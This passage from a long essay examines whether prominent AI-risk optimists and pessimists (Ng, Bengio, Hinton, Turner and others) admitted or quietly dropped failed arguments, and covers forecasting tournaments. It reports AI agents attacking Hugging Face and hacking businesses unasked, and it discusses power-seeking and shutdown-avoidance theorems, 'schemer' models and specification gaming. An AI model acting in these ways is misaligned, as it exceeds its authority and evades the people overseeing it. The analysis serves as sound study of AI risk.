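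Ng's evidence for the new figure is at least concrete. He wouldn't trust a leading language model by itself to set priorities in his calendar, screen job applicants or choose his lunch order, and his team had needed a lot of custom work to build a decent screening program. These claims can be tested, and if models soon do all three tasks unaided, he should shorten his estimate again. In January 2026, in *Technical Insights*, he called AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI) a term of hype and proposed a new version of the Turing test to detect it. A clear test would make false claims of AGI easier to dismiss, but it would give no warning, because a system would pass only once AGI had arrived. Etzioni left the Turing test off his list for the same reason.

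Ng now relies on other arguments when he talks about extinction. In September 2026 he called the fear "much more science fiction than science", but granted that AI brings cybersecurity risks (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). The next month he told a conference in New Delhi that companies exaggerate the danger to get publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to suppress free rival models. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) also reports that he regards the Hugging Face attack as a set of engineering problems. He said that nobody can control planes perfectly, but that engineers made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and that AI is now in the middle of that process.

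Companies may well profit from alarming people, which explains why an executive might exaggerate, but not why Russell gave the same warning as a professor in 2016, or why the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Ng has interests too. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI, and he worries that hype is keeping students out of the field.

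The comparison with planes is a serious argument, and Barnett and colleagues make it as well. But it reverses what Ng said about Mars. In 2015 he didn't know how anyone could work on the problem productively. By 2026 he thought there was "important engineering work to be done" and that engineers were busy doing it. He could say that securing today's agents is a different job from restraining an evil superintelligence, and pessimists would partly agree. But if fixing agents is how people will learn to control stronger machines, as the comparison implies, then work on the distant problem has already begun. Ng has replaced his old claim without saying so. To make the new one testable, he could say how soon he expects such attacks to become rarer as developers work on them.

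### New optimists with other arguments

In the 2015 discussion of Ng's interview, one commenter observed that the most outspoken people who thought AI risk was overhyped mostly argued that advanced AI was not close, and named LeCun, Bengio and Ng as examples. None of the three silently dropped the argument. LeCun still thinks machines will reach a cat's level of intelligence before a person's, although he now talks more about safer designs. Ng still says advanced AI is decades away. Bengio changed his mind about the danger and said so.

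Several prominent optimists who became known after Etzioni and Ng never relied on the claim that advanced AI is far off. Barnett and his colleagues argue that people can align AI by ordinary trial and error. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect even very capable AI to take decades to spread through the economy because organizations are slow to change how they work. Their argument still includes some delay, but in the adoption of AI rather than its invention.

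Those five, counting only Barnett from his group, and the three from 2015 make eight people. In the first period, all three optimists argued that AI was too distant to worry about. By the second, Bengio had left the optimists and five people had joined, so only two of the seven relied on that argument. The share fell from 100% to 29%, although nobody dropped the argument without saying so. The eight are not a random sample, but they show how easily an outsider could think optimists had changed their argument when the group had merely gained new members.

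Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, also newcomers, kept Etzioni's idea of a warning and improved it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 statement, they asked how one species drives another extinct. It can compete with the other species for resources, hunt or over-consume it, or alter its environment. For AI to do the first, people would have to fully automate mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, because until then the machines would depend on humans to keep them running. For the second, someone would have to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. The third would require an enormous growth in data centres. Richards and colleagues call such developments checkpoints, at which people could see the danger and step in.

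These are better warnings than the canaries in one respect, since they track the means to do harm and not just cleverness. A machine that writes good poetry but can't keep its own power stations running may be less dangerous than you would guess from its test scores. But a checkpoint protects people only if they stop there, and companies will automate factories and power plants because it is profitable. Richards and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, a superintelligence better than people at almost any mental task. They considered that it might manipulate people into helping it, and recommended public education and software like phishing filters. Those measures are sensible against today's swindlers but seem a weak defence against such a system.

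### Whether confidence moved

Losing the distance argument needn't turn an optimist into a pessimist, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in 2020 an optimist gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and thought that if it did, the chance of catastrophe was 2%. The risk from early AI was then 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. Suppose also that the dialogue canary had a 60% chance of dying within three years if AI was close and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Once it dies, the chance that AI is close rises to

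(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%,

and the risk rises to 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8%. That is still small, and the person is still an optimist, but the risk is four times what it was. To go on saying 0.2%, the optimist would have to cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%, which means finding new evidence that people can control the machines.

Bengio raised his estimate of the danger, so he is no longer one of the optimists whose confidence we are trying to measure. The newer optimists had never relied on AI being distant. Etzioni has apparently never given a figure for the risk, so there is nothing to compare. Ng hasn't either, but his tone has hardened. In 2023 he didn't understand how AI could cause extinction and wanted to hear from people who thought it could, and by October 2026 he was calling the idea ridiculous. Over the same period his own estimate of the distance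 looked shorter than it had in 2015, and AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The companies' incentives might be a reason to trust their warnings less, but they don't make AI easier to control. His main reason for thinking that engineers will manage is the safety record of aircraft, which isn't new evidence because it was already excellent when he was talking about Mars.

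## Bengio, Hinton and Turner: people who said they were wrong

Bengio left the optimists openly, publishing an essay in August 2023 that set out his old beliefs and explained which he had given up and why. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, withdrew a forecast the same year. Alex Turner moved the other way. He had helped write the best-known mathematical argument that AIs will tend to seek power, and later said publicly that he had misjudged what it showed.

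### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Bengio was more cautious than LeCun in their 2019 exchange. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said superhuman machines were "not for tomorrow" and that researchers had ideas that might lead to solutions, "Or maybe not!" He found it hard to completely deny that such machines might one day defeat people's attempts to give them harmless objectives, and he thought it was not too early to study the problem.

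Bengio was more critical of himself four years later. The table lists the old beliefs he attributes to himself in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* and what he replaced them with.

| Question | What he says he used to think | What he thought by August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach human level? | In decades to centuries | In 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
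| Does it matter that people can use AI research for harm as well as good? | He mostly ignored it | He had been "wrong and short-sighted" |
| Could people lose control of superhuman AI? | Perhaps, in a distant future | It could help cause a catastrophe within a few years |
| Should researchers work on safety now? | Some should, but it was hard to plan for unknown machines | Urgently, since nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable |

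Bengio sounds a little more worried in his 2019 comments than this description suggests. He writes in the essay that it had never crossed his mind that some code should not be in everyone's hands, but he had raised with LeCun the danger of greedy users. Both can be true, because someone can fear misuse without thinking about what to publish. Still, unlike Tetlock's experts, Bengio seems if anything to remember his old views as worse than they were.

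Bengio kept several of his earlier beliefs. He had worked for decades on the hypothesis that a few simple principles explain intelligence, and he counts the success of learning machines as evidence for it. He still expects AI to bring great benefits if people can control it. He also did not adopt Yudkowsky's confidence in doom, and wrote that such certainty is just as incompatible with an open mind as mocking the danger as science fiction.

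Bengio's new timeline is a definite prediction. Counting from August 2023, his 90% range for human-level AI runs from 2028 to 2043, which leaves a 10% chance for all dates outside it combined. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2044, he will have been wrong. His earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" was so broad that it could hardly have been proved wrong.

### His reasons

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned better, although he thought its makers had probably just used more computing power and data, without any fundamental change. He had also spent over two years on his own method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, and he began to think it might close the remaining gap. That last reason is harder for other people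 to check than a chatbot's abilities.

He took another argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. The argument was that machines that only matched the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass people, because computers calculate exactly and can copy what they have learned to one another. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and an ordinary gigabit connection carries roughly 25 million times as much.

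This evidence bears mostly on timing. A fluent chatbot doesn't show that a stronger machine would escape control, and Bengio had understood the arguments about control since he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book. He recalls in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he had set them aside by telling himself that the danger was remote and that others would find a fix in time. If he had been counting on decades, losing them was a good reason to worry more, even without a new argument about control. Etzioni and Ng also relied on the danger being far off.

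Bengio (2025) also gives a personal reason in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He told an audience that he had not taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that love, not fear, had moved him. That love isn't evidence about what machines will do, but it may explain why he stopped discounting evidence he already had.

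He thinks similar psychology explains why his colleagues resist. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, and accepting that it might contribute to a disaster threatens their self-worth, so they look for reassuring arguments. In the 2026 letter he says he fell into this "trap of motivated reasoning" himself. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle who is right. LeCun could reply that a grandfather's fear distorts his reasoning too, and Bengio concedes in the 2023 essay that biases probably still affect his thinking.

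About a year after that essay, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answered objections he had heard, including some he used to accept. Some people thought human-level AI was decades away, and he replied that laws and treaties may take decades too. Others trusted companies to build only well-behaved machines, and he gave them a more specific argument. Suppose developers give a machine a goal G and a description S, in ordinary language, of what it must not do. If the machine can easily achieve G within every reasonable reading of S, all goes well. If it can't, it has to search harder and is then likely to find a reading that satisfies the letter of S but defeats its purpose, as a company's lawyers do with tax law.

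The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in roughly this situation, which Bengio had described two years earlier. His revised view therefore gets some credit for a successful prediction, though he shares it with the other safety researchers whose work he drew on.

### More hope, and more alarm

In January 2026 Bengio said in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, but that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. The reason was his work on what he calls Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025.

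Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would answer questions by forming hypotheses about the world and calculating how probable each answer is. It would have no lasting goals and would take no actions apart from giving those probabilities. Bengio compares today's models to actors, which developers train first to imitate people and then to please them. He wants to train something more like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they say.

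LawZero labels its training data to record that someone made a statement, without assuming the statement is true. If a job candidate says "I agree with you", the data would record that the candidate said it, which is true even though the candidate may only want the job. The machine then has to infer whether agreement or ambition better explains the remark, and it can learn about ambition this way without becoming ambitious.

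Such a machine could guard a less trustworthy AI agent. When the agent proposes an action, the guard uses the data it has learned from to estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a chosen limit. Predicting harm requires knowledge but no goals, so in principle the guard has no goal that lying would serve.

In LawZero's formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and his co-authors argue that a predictor trained this way can be honest about agents without becoming one. They add that their guarantees cover only goals that arise inside the predictor and don't stop anyone from building it into a larger system that has goals.

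Bengio says that he has new grounds to hope for a remedy. He doesn't have to retract what he wrote in 2023, that nobody knew "yet" how to make an AI agent controllable, because that left open the possibility that somebody would find out. He also presents the hope as new and doesn't claim to have believed in a solution all along. He admitted to Goldman that few others who worry about catastrophic risks share it.

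Later statements support this reading. In September he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that one extreme outcome "could be the destruction of humanity", according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In the October letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that people control. He also wrote that developers must slow down.

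Some invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose people stay in control only if a safe design is ready in time and developers use it. If the chance of a design rises from 20% to 60% while the chance that developers would use it falls from 50% to 20%, the chance of staying in control rises from 10% to 12%. Bengio gives no such figures in these statements, so we can't tell how far his overall estimate has moved.

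Like Bengio, LeCun recommends a new kind of machine that would be safe by design, but he sees its feasibility as a reason for calm, while Bengio sees it as a reason to buy time. Each man leads an organization that is developing the kind of machine he recommends. Canada and Germany awarded Bengio's organization, LawZero, CAN$300 million in September 2026, so he now has an institutional interest in people believing that the danger is serious and that his remedy is promising.

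### Hinton's shorter retraction

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and gave up an old claim in a couple of sentences to the New York Times. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, then added, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

Hinton cited models like GPT-4, which knew far more than any person despite having many fewer connections than a brain. This suggested to him that computers might have a better way of learning than brains do. He also pointed out that many copies of one model can study different material and pool the results, an argument that Bengio borrowed.

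Hinton has given different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's views, quotes him as calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Hinton says his lower figures allow for the opinions of people who disagree with him. That is sensible, but it means he counts as a pessimist only if we go by his own judgement rather than the number he would give a government. By September 2026 he had joined the calls to slow AI development (WBUR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026).

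Hinton has also expected too much of AI. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ them. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This was a partial admission, and the experts Tetlock studied often made the same excuse about timing.

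### What Turner took back

Turner's best-known result generalizes Russell's coffee robot example. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that certain symmetries in a machine's surroundings are enough to make optimal policies, the plans that earn the most reward, tend to seek power. In practice, seeking power often means keeping options open.

In a simple example, a machine can turn left, where someone will switch it off, or right, where it can choose among three other endings. If each of the four endings gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The optimal policy therefore turns right and avoids the off switch for three-quarters of the possible goals.

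Turner still accepts the mathematics, but he has withdrawn the claim that results about optimal policies carry over to the machines developers train. In modern training, reward is a number that determines how strongly the training program adjusts the network after each attempt, and the finished network need not act to increase that number. So the theorem doesn't imply that three-quarters of trained machines would avoid the off switch.

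A critic told Turner early on that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. Turner later wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree", and that ignoring the point was a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He estimates that he lost thousands of hours to it. He has criticized his own papers by name, so someone who finds the old argument can find the correction too. The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that power-seeking theorems, including Turner's, support fears of catastrophe, and he raises five challenges to them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

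In March 2024 Turner attacked a wider set of arguments in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024; x-risk is short for existential risk). He concluded that there was too little evidence that language models would become an existential danger without anyone directing them towards a large-scale task. One of his targets was a counting argument about "schemers", machines that behave well in training to gain power later. According to this argument, many different hidden goals would lead a machine to scheme, while honest good behaviour requires fairly specific goals, so training will probably produce a schemer.

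Turner repeated Belrose and Pope's reply to the counting argument. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after seeing 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The rules that fit those 992 sums but give wrong answers elsewhere vastly outnumber the correct rule. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should have failed on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

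Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had made counting arguments himself, replied that he had always been counting settings of a network's parameters, not the rules the network might follow. Turner didn't believe him, because both agreed that nobody understood those settings well enough to count them. Barnett and MIRI had a similar dispute about what someone had originally meant. Turner said he had removed a common reason to expect scheming but had not shown that scheming was impossible.

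He also listed dangers he still took seriously, including people who build AI agents and set them to work on huge projects, companies that hand over decisions because their competitors do, and governments that misuse the technology.

In an August 2026 interview, Doom Debates' *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he recalled that until late 2021 he had put the chance of doom at about 80% to 85% if people developed human-level AI. By the time of the interview, his estimate had fallen to 25%, which divides the odds by about 14. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure assumed that human-level AI would arrive and the later one may not.

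Turner has since sounded more worried. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), a tabloid report of a talk he gave in New Delhi that October, attributes to him an estimate that AI has a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. He told NDTV, in *"OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World": Ex-Google Researcher*, that agents were hacking into real businesses "without being asked to", and that OpenAI and Anthropic should both slow down. The July attack also bears on his 2024 conclusion, because the agents had tasks to do but nobody had directed them towards anything on that scale. He ought to say whether he still thinks the evidence is thin.

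Turner started as a pessimist and Bengio as an optimist, but they now hold rather similar views. Both are fairly hopeful about the technical problem but think companies are moving too fast. Neither fits the definition of an optimist or plainly says that catastrophe is likely.

Other pessimists who became less worried and said so are harder to find. Bengio is one, at least as of January 2026. Yudkowsky has also explicitly retracted a view, but he became more worried. As a young man in the 1990s, he wanted people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed it would be good. In 2008 he described this at length as a grave mistake.

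### Why the people who stay look stubborn

Turner complained to Doom Debates that Yudkowsky had been wrong about some aspects of alignment and did not acknowledge it. By then Turner had left LessWrong, where he had once been one of the highest-rated contributors. Anyone who judges pessimists by reading the site today will see Yudkowsky's defenders more often than Turner. The same problem arises in judging any group whose members leave when they change their minds.

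Suppose a camp has 100 members, and 30 of them publicly admit that an important argument was wrong. Twenty of the 30 lose so much confidence that they leave. Ten of the 80 who remain have admitted an error, so an observer who looks only at current members finds a rate of 12.5% instead of the true 30%.

Average confidence can mislead even more. In a hypothetical group of pessimists, half put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and half at 60%, for an average of 75%. Then reassuring evidence halves everyone's odds. The first half's estimate falls to about 82%, and the second half's falls to about 43%, so the second half stop calling themselves pessimists. Everyone has become less worried, but the average among pessimists has risen from 75% to about 82%.

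Optimists can produce the same illusion. If half of them put the risk at 1% and half at 9%, and alarming evidence doubles everyone's odds, the estimates become about 2% and 17%. People at 17% probably no longer call themselves optimists, so the average among those who still do drops from 5% to about 2%, even though each of them is more worried than before.

Counting Bengio and Turner by their present views would make both camps look more stubborn than they were. Counting people with the camp they belonged to when the evidence came in avoids this. Bengio's retraction then goes on the optimists' record and Turner's on the pessimists'.

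### How often scientists admit mistakes

Psychologists have studied this problem among scientists in general. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, published in 2021, Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited researchers to write publicly about findings of their own that they no longer trusted because of mistakes they took responsibility for. They received only 13 statements. In the team's anonymous survey of 315 scientists from various fields, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. They had made this public in fewer than a fifth of those cases.

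The survey can't give an exact rate for all scientists, because those with doubts may have been more willing to answer it. But it suggests that scientists who lose faith in their own work usually say nothing. If so, an optimist or pessimist who stops using an old argument without saying so is behaving as most researchers do, and Bengio and Turner are exceptions.

Fear for one's reputation may be part of the reason, though the fear seems exaggerated. Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists about a finding that other researchers had failed to reproduce. Some imagined that the finding was their own and others that it was somebody else's. The scientists expected the failure to damage their own reputation more than it would lower their opinion of a colleague. They also thought better of a scientist who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't.

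These cases were imaginary and had a fairly clear result, while the old claims about AI have rarely failed so clearly. Admitting an error is also easier for some people than for others. Bengio is the most cited living scientist, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), and a student who recants has no such record to rely on. The people in the experiment also weren't judging a friend or an ally. LessWrong had been an intellectual community for Turner for years, and he said he had felt more understood among the friends he met through it.

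## Forecasts that were scored: a tournament, Brooks's scorecard and AI 2027

People who publish forecasts with dates find it harder to keep quiet about their mistakes, because once the date passes, anyone can check what happened and ask them about it. Since 2018, several people and groups have made such forecasts about AI and later scored them. Their records are probably the best evidence on whether a failed prediction changes what people believe about the danger from AI.

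### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. The others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about events a year or two away. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT could not have influenced anyone's answers.

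Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams from their own group, argued in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Questions about dates as distant as 2100 can't be resolved in time to award prizes, so on those the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages effort, but it doesn't test whether the group is right.

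The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

Four months of argument hardly moved either group towards the other. As Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers had expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both groups could accept. The median expert put the chance of extinction at only 3%. The two groups couldn't agree even though they were much closer to each other than Yudkowsky is to Hanson.

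### How the forecasts did by 2025

Events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups had expected too little progress, and the superforecasters had expected less than the experts. The table shows how likely each group had thought it that AI would do as well as it did, drawing on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

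| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its best score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The experts' 8.6% was close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

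Something with a 9.7% chance happens about one time in ten, so one such surprise is only weak evidence of bad forecasting. Four independent surprises would be much stronger evidence, but all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four. The direction of the mistake should still worry an optimist, because AI became capable sooner than most of these forecasters thought likely.

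How much the AI results should worry the superforecasters depends on whether being right about progress makes the experts more likely to be right about danger. A superforecaster might give the experts' whole outlook, including the 3% risk, a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise put the risk at 0.1%. The overall estimate is then 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.39%, almost exactly the group's median. The experts had thought the AI results about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the results are treated as a single piece of evidence, the chance that the experts' outlook is right rises from 10% to about 22%. The estimate of extinction risk nearly doubles but stays below 1%, at 0.22 × 3% + 0.78 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%.

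But someone can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and how worried they were about the long run. Many of those questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is a weak test of whether the more worried participants understood AI better. Still, it counts against claims that good forecasters in general are calm about AI, or that they are alarmed.

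### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The two sides might have failed to agree for a simple reason, such as too little time or a poor understanding of each other's views. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes the report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

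The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. All 11 members of the "concerned" group were experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The results therefore describe these two camps rather than forecasters or experts in general.

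The participants had eight weeks to read, write to one another and talk on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't what changed their forecasts.

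Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Different predictions about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points.

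The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said they would respond to real demonstrations, such as machines seeking power in harmful ways or new technologies able to kill on a large scale. The concerned group cared more about how alignment research would go. An experiment might therefore settle a question for one group without changing the other's view.

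The two groups disagreed much less about the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics also saw a 30% chance of a bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the concerned group 40%. Bad outcomes included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. But the groups still differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

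This makes the sceptics unusual optimists. They thought the world changes slowly even after a powerful technology arrives, so most of the danger lay centuries away. Unlike Ng and Etzioni, they didn't think powerful AI was distant, and many weren't confident that it would turn out well. Their 0.12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 depends heavily on their belief that change is slow, so it isn't simply a judgement that AI is safe.

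The sceptics said in advance what would change their minds, which is rare in this debate and close to the bets Tetlock recommends. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of demonstration they had asked for, although it did not show that the agents could survive on their own outside their developers' computers. Suppose a sceptic thinks such an attack is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe this century as if it isn't. The sceptic's estimate of catastrophe should then rise from 0.12% to about 1.2%. A sceptic could make that full change and still seem unmoved to someone whose estimate is 20%.

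### Faster progress and greater danger

News reports often treat an earlier date for advanced AI as a higher estimate of the danger, but the two can move separately. Let A be the arrival of AI that outperforms people by 2100 and C a catastrophe that it causes by then. Then the risk is

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A).

The median sceptic in the collaboration already put P(A) at about 90%, so becoming certain of A would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Powerful AI arriving in 2035 instead of 2070 would matter to such a person only if it changed P(C|A), for instance by giving governments less time to prepare. Faster progress matters much more to an optimist who had relied on AI being distant, because it raises P(A).

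This distinction matters for the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI researchers, executives, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like farming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

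Both groups revised upward, and the more doubtful group revised more. Still, 74% of people stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that. Barely changing an answer after nine months of rapid progress is reasonable for people who had expected that progress, but otherwise it needs explaining.

The panel's date for human-level AI looks late, partly because the question is demanding. Most panelists must agree that an AI on sale can outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly mental occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The experts' 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts think it more likely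 than not by around 2057.

The panel's near-term forecasts suggest that many experts still expect AI to progress too slowly. METR measures the longest software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos at 3.1 hours.

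The median expert also expected the record to reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings, so getting there in mid-2030 would mean about three years per doubling, although the record had just doubled within three weeks. Most panelists had probably answered before they saw the Mythos result, and a single jump isn't a trend. But *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute report from the panel, remarked that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

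The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do on both these questions, the reverse of 2022. The panel is a different set of people from the tournament, so this doesn't show that any individual superforecaster changed their mind. About 70% of the superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public. But someone can expect a good result overall and still see a 5% chance of disaster, so these figures don't measure the risk either.

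In the panel's next wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did ask about the risk directly, with two questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, one covering every cause and one covering AI alone. The institute will need to ask the same people again to learn whether faster progress has made them more afraid. The panel and the 2022 tournament did not have all the same members, so a difference between their answers would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

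### Two sets of self-graded predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018 (Brooks 2018). He promised to score them every January until 2050. He mainly argues that new technologies take much longer to spread than enthusiasts expect. In 2014 he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years, a view close to Ng's.

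Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland made predictions from the other side in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with three co-authors, including Alexander. It describes, month by month, how AI takes over programming at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills everyone. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its detail. They based the timing on Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that outdoes the best programmers was 2030, so a delay counts against Kokotajlo more than against him.

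Both sets of authors chose their own questions and marked their own answers, which leaves them some room for leniency. Brooks's phrasing gives him more. He labels each prediction NET, for no earlier than a given year, BY, for a deadline, or NIML, for not in his lifetime. A NET prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so a prediction that an invention will come no earlier than 2028 is correct even if it never comes. Of the 14 entries in his table on AI and robotics, only five have a BY date. He is frank about the effect in Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he calls his forecasts for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but expects to mark them as not wrong.

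*AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong because it makes numerical predictions, which can turn out to be too high or too low. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) was written for the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo leads. It compared the predicted speed of change with the actual speed and concluded that change was happening at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, if the scenario predicted that a company's revenue would double in a given period and it grew by 65%, the pace would be roughly 65%.

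Seven of the authors' 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, and most of those had done well. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category so that computing didn't dominate, which gave them a lower mark. They also published a spreadsheet that lets anyone work out a different figure.

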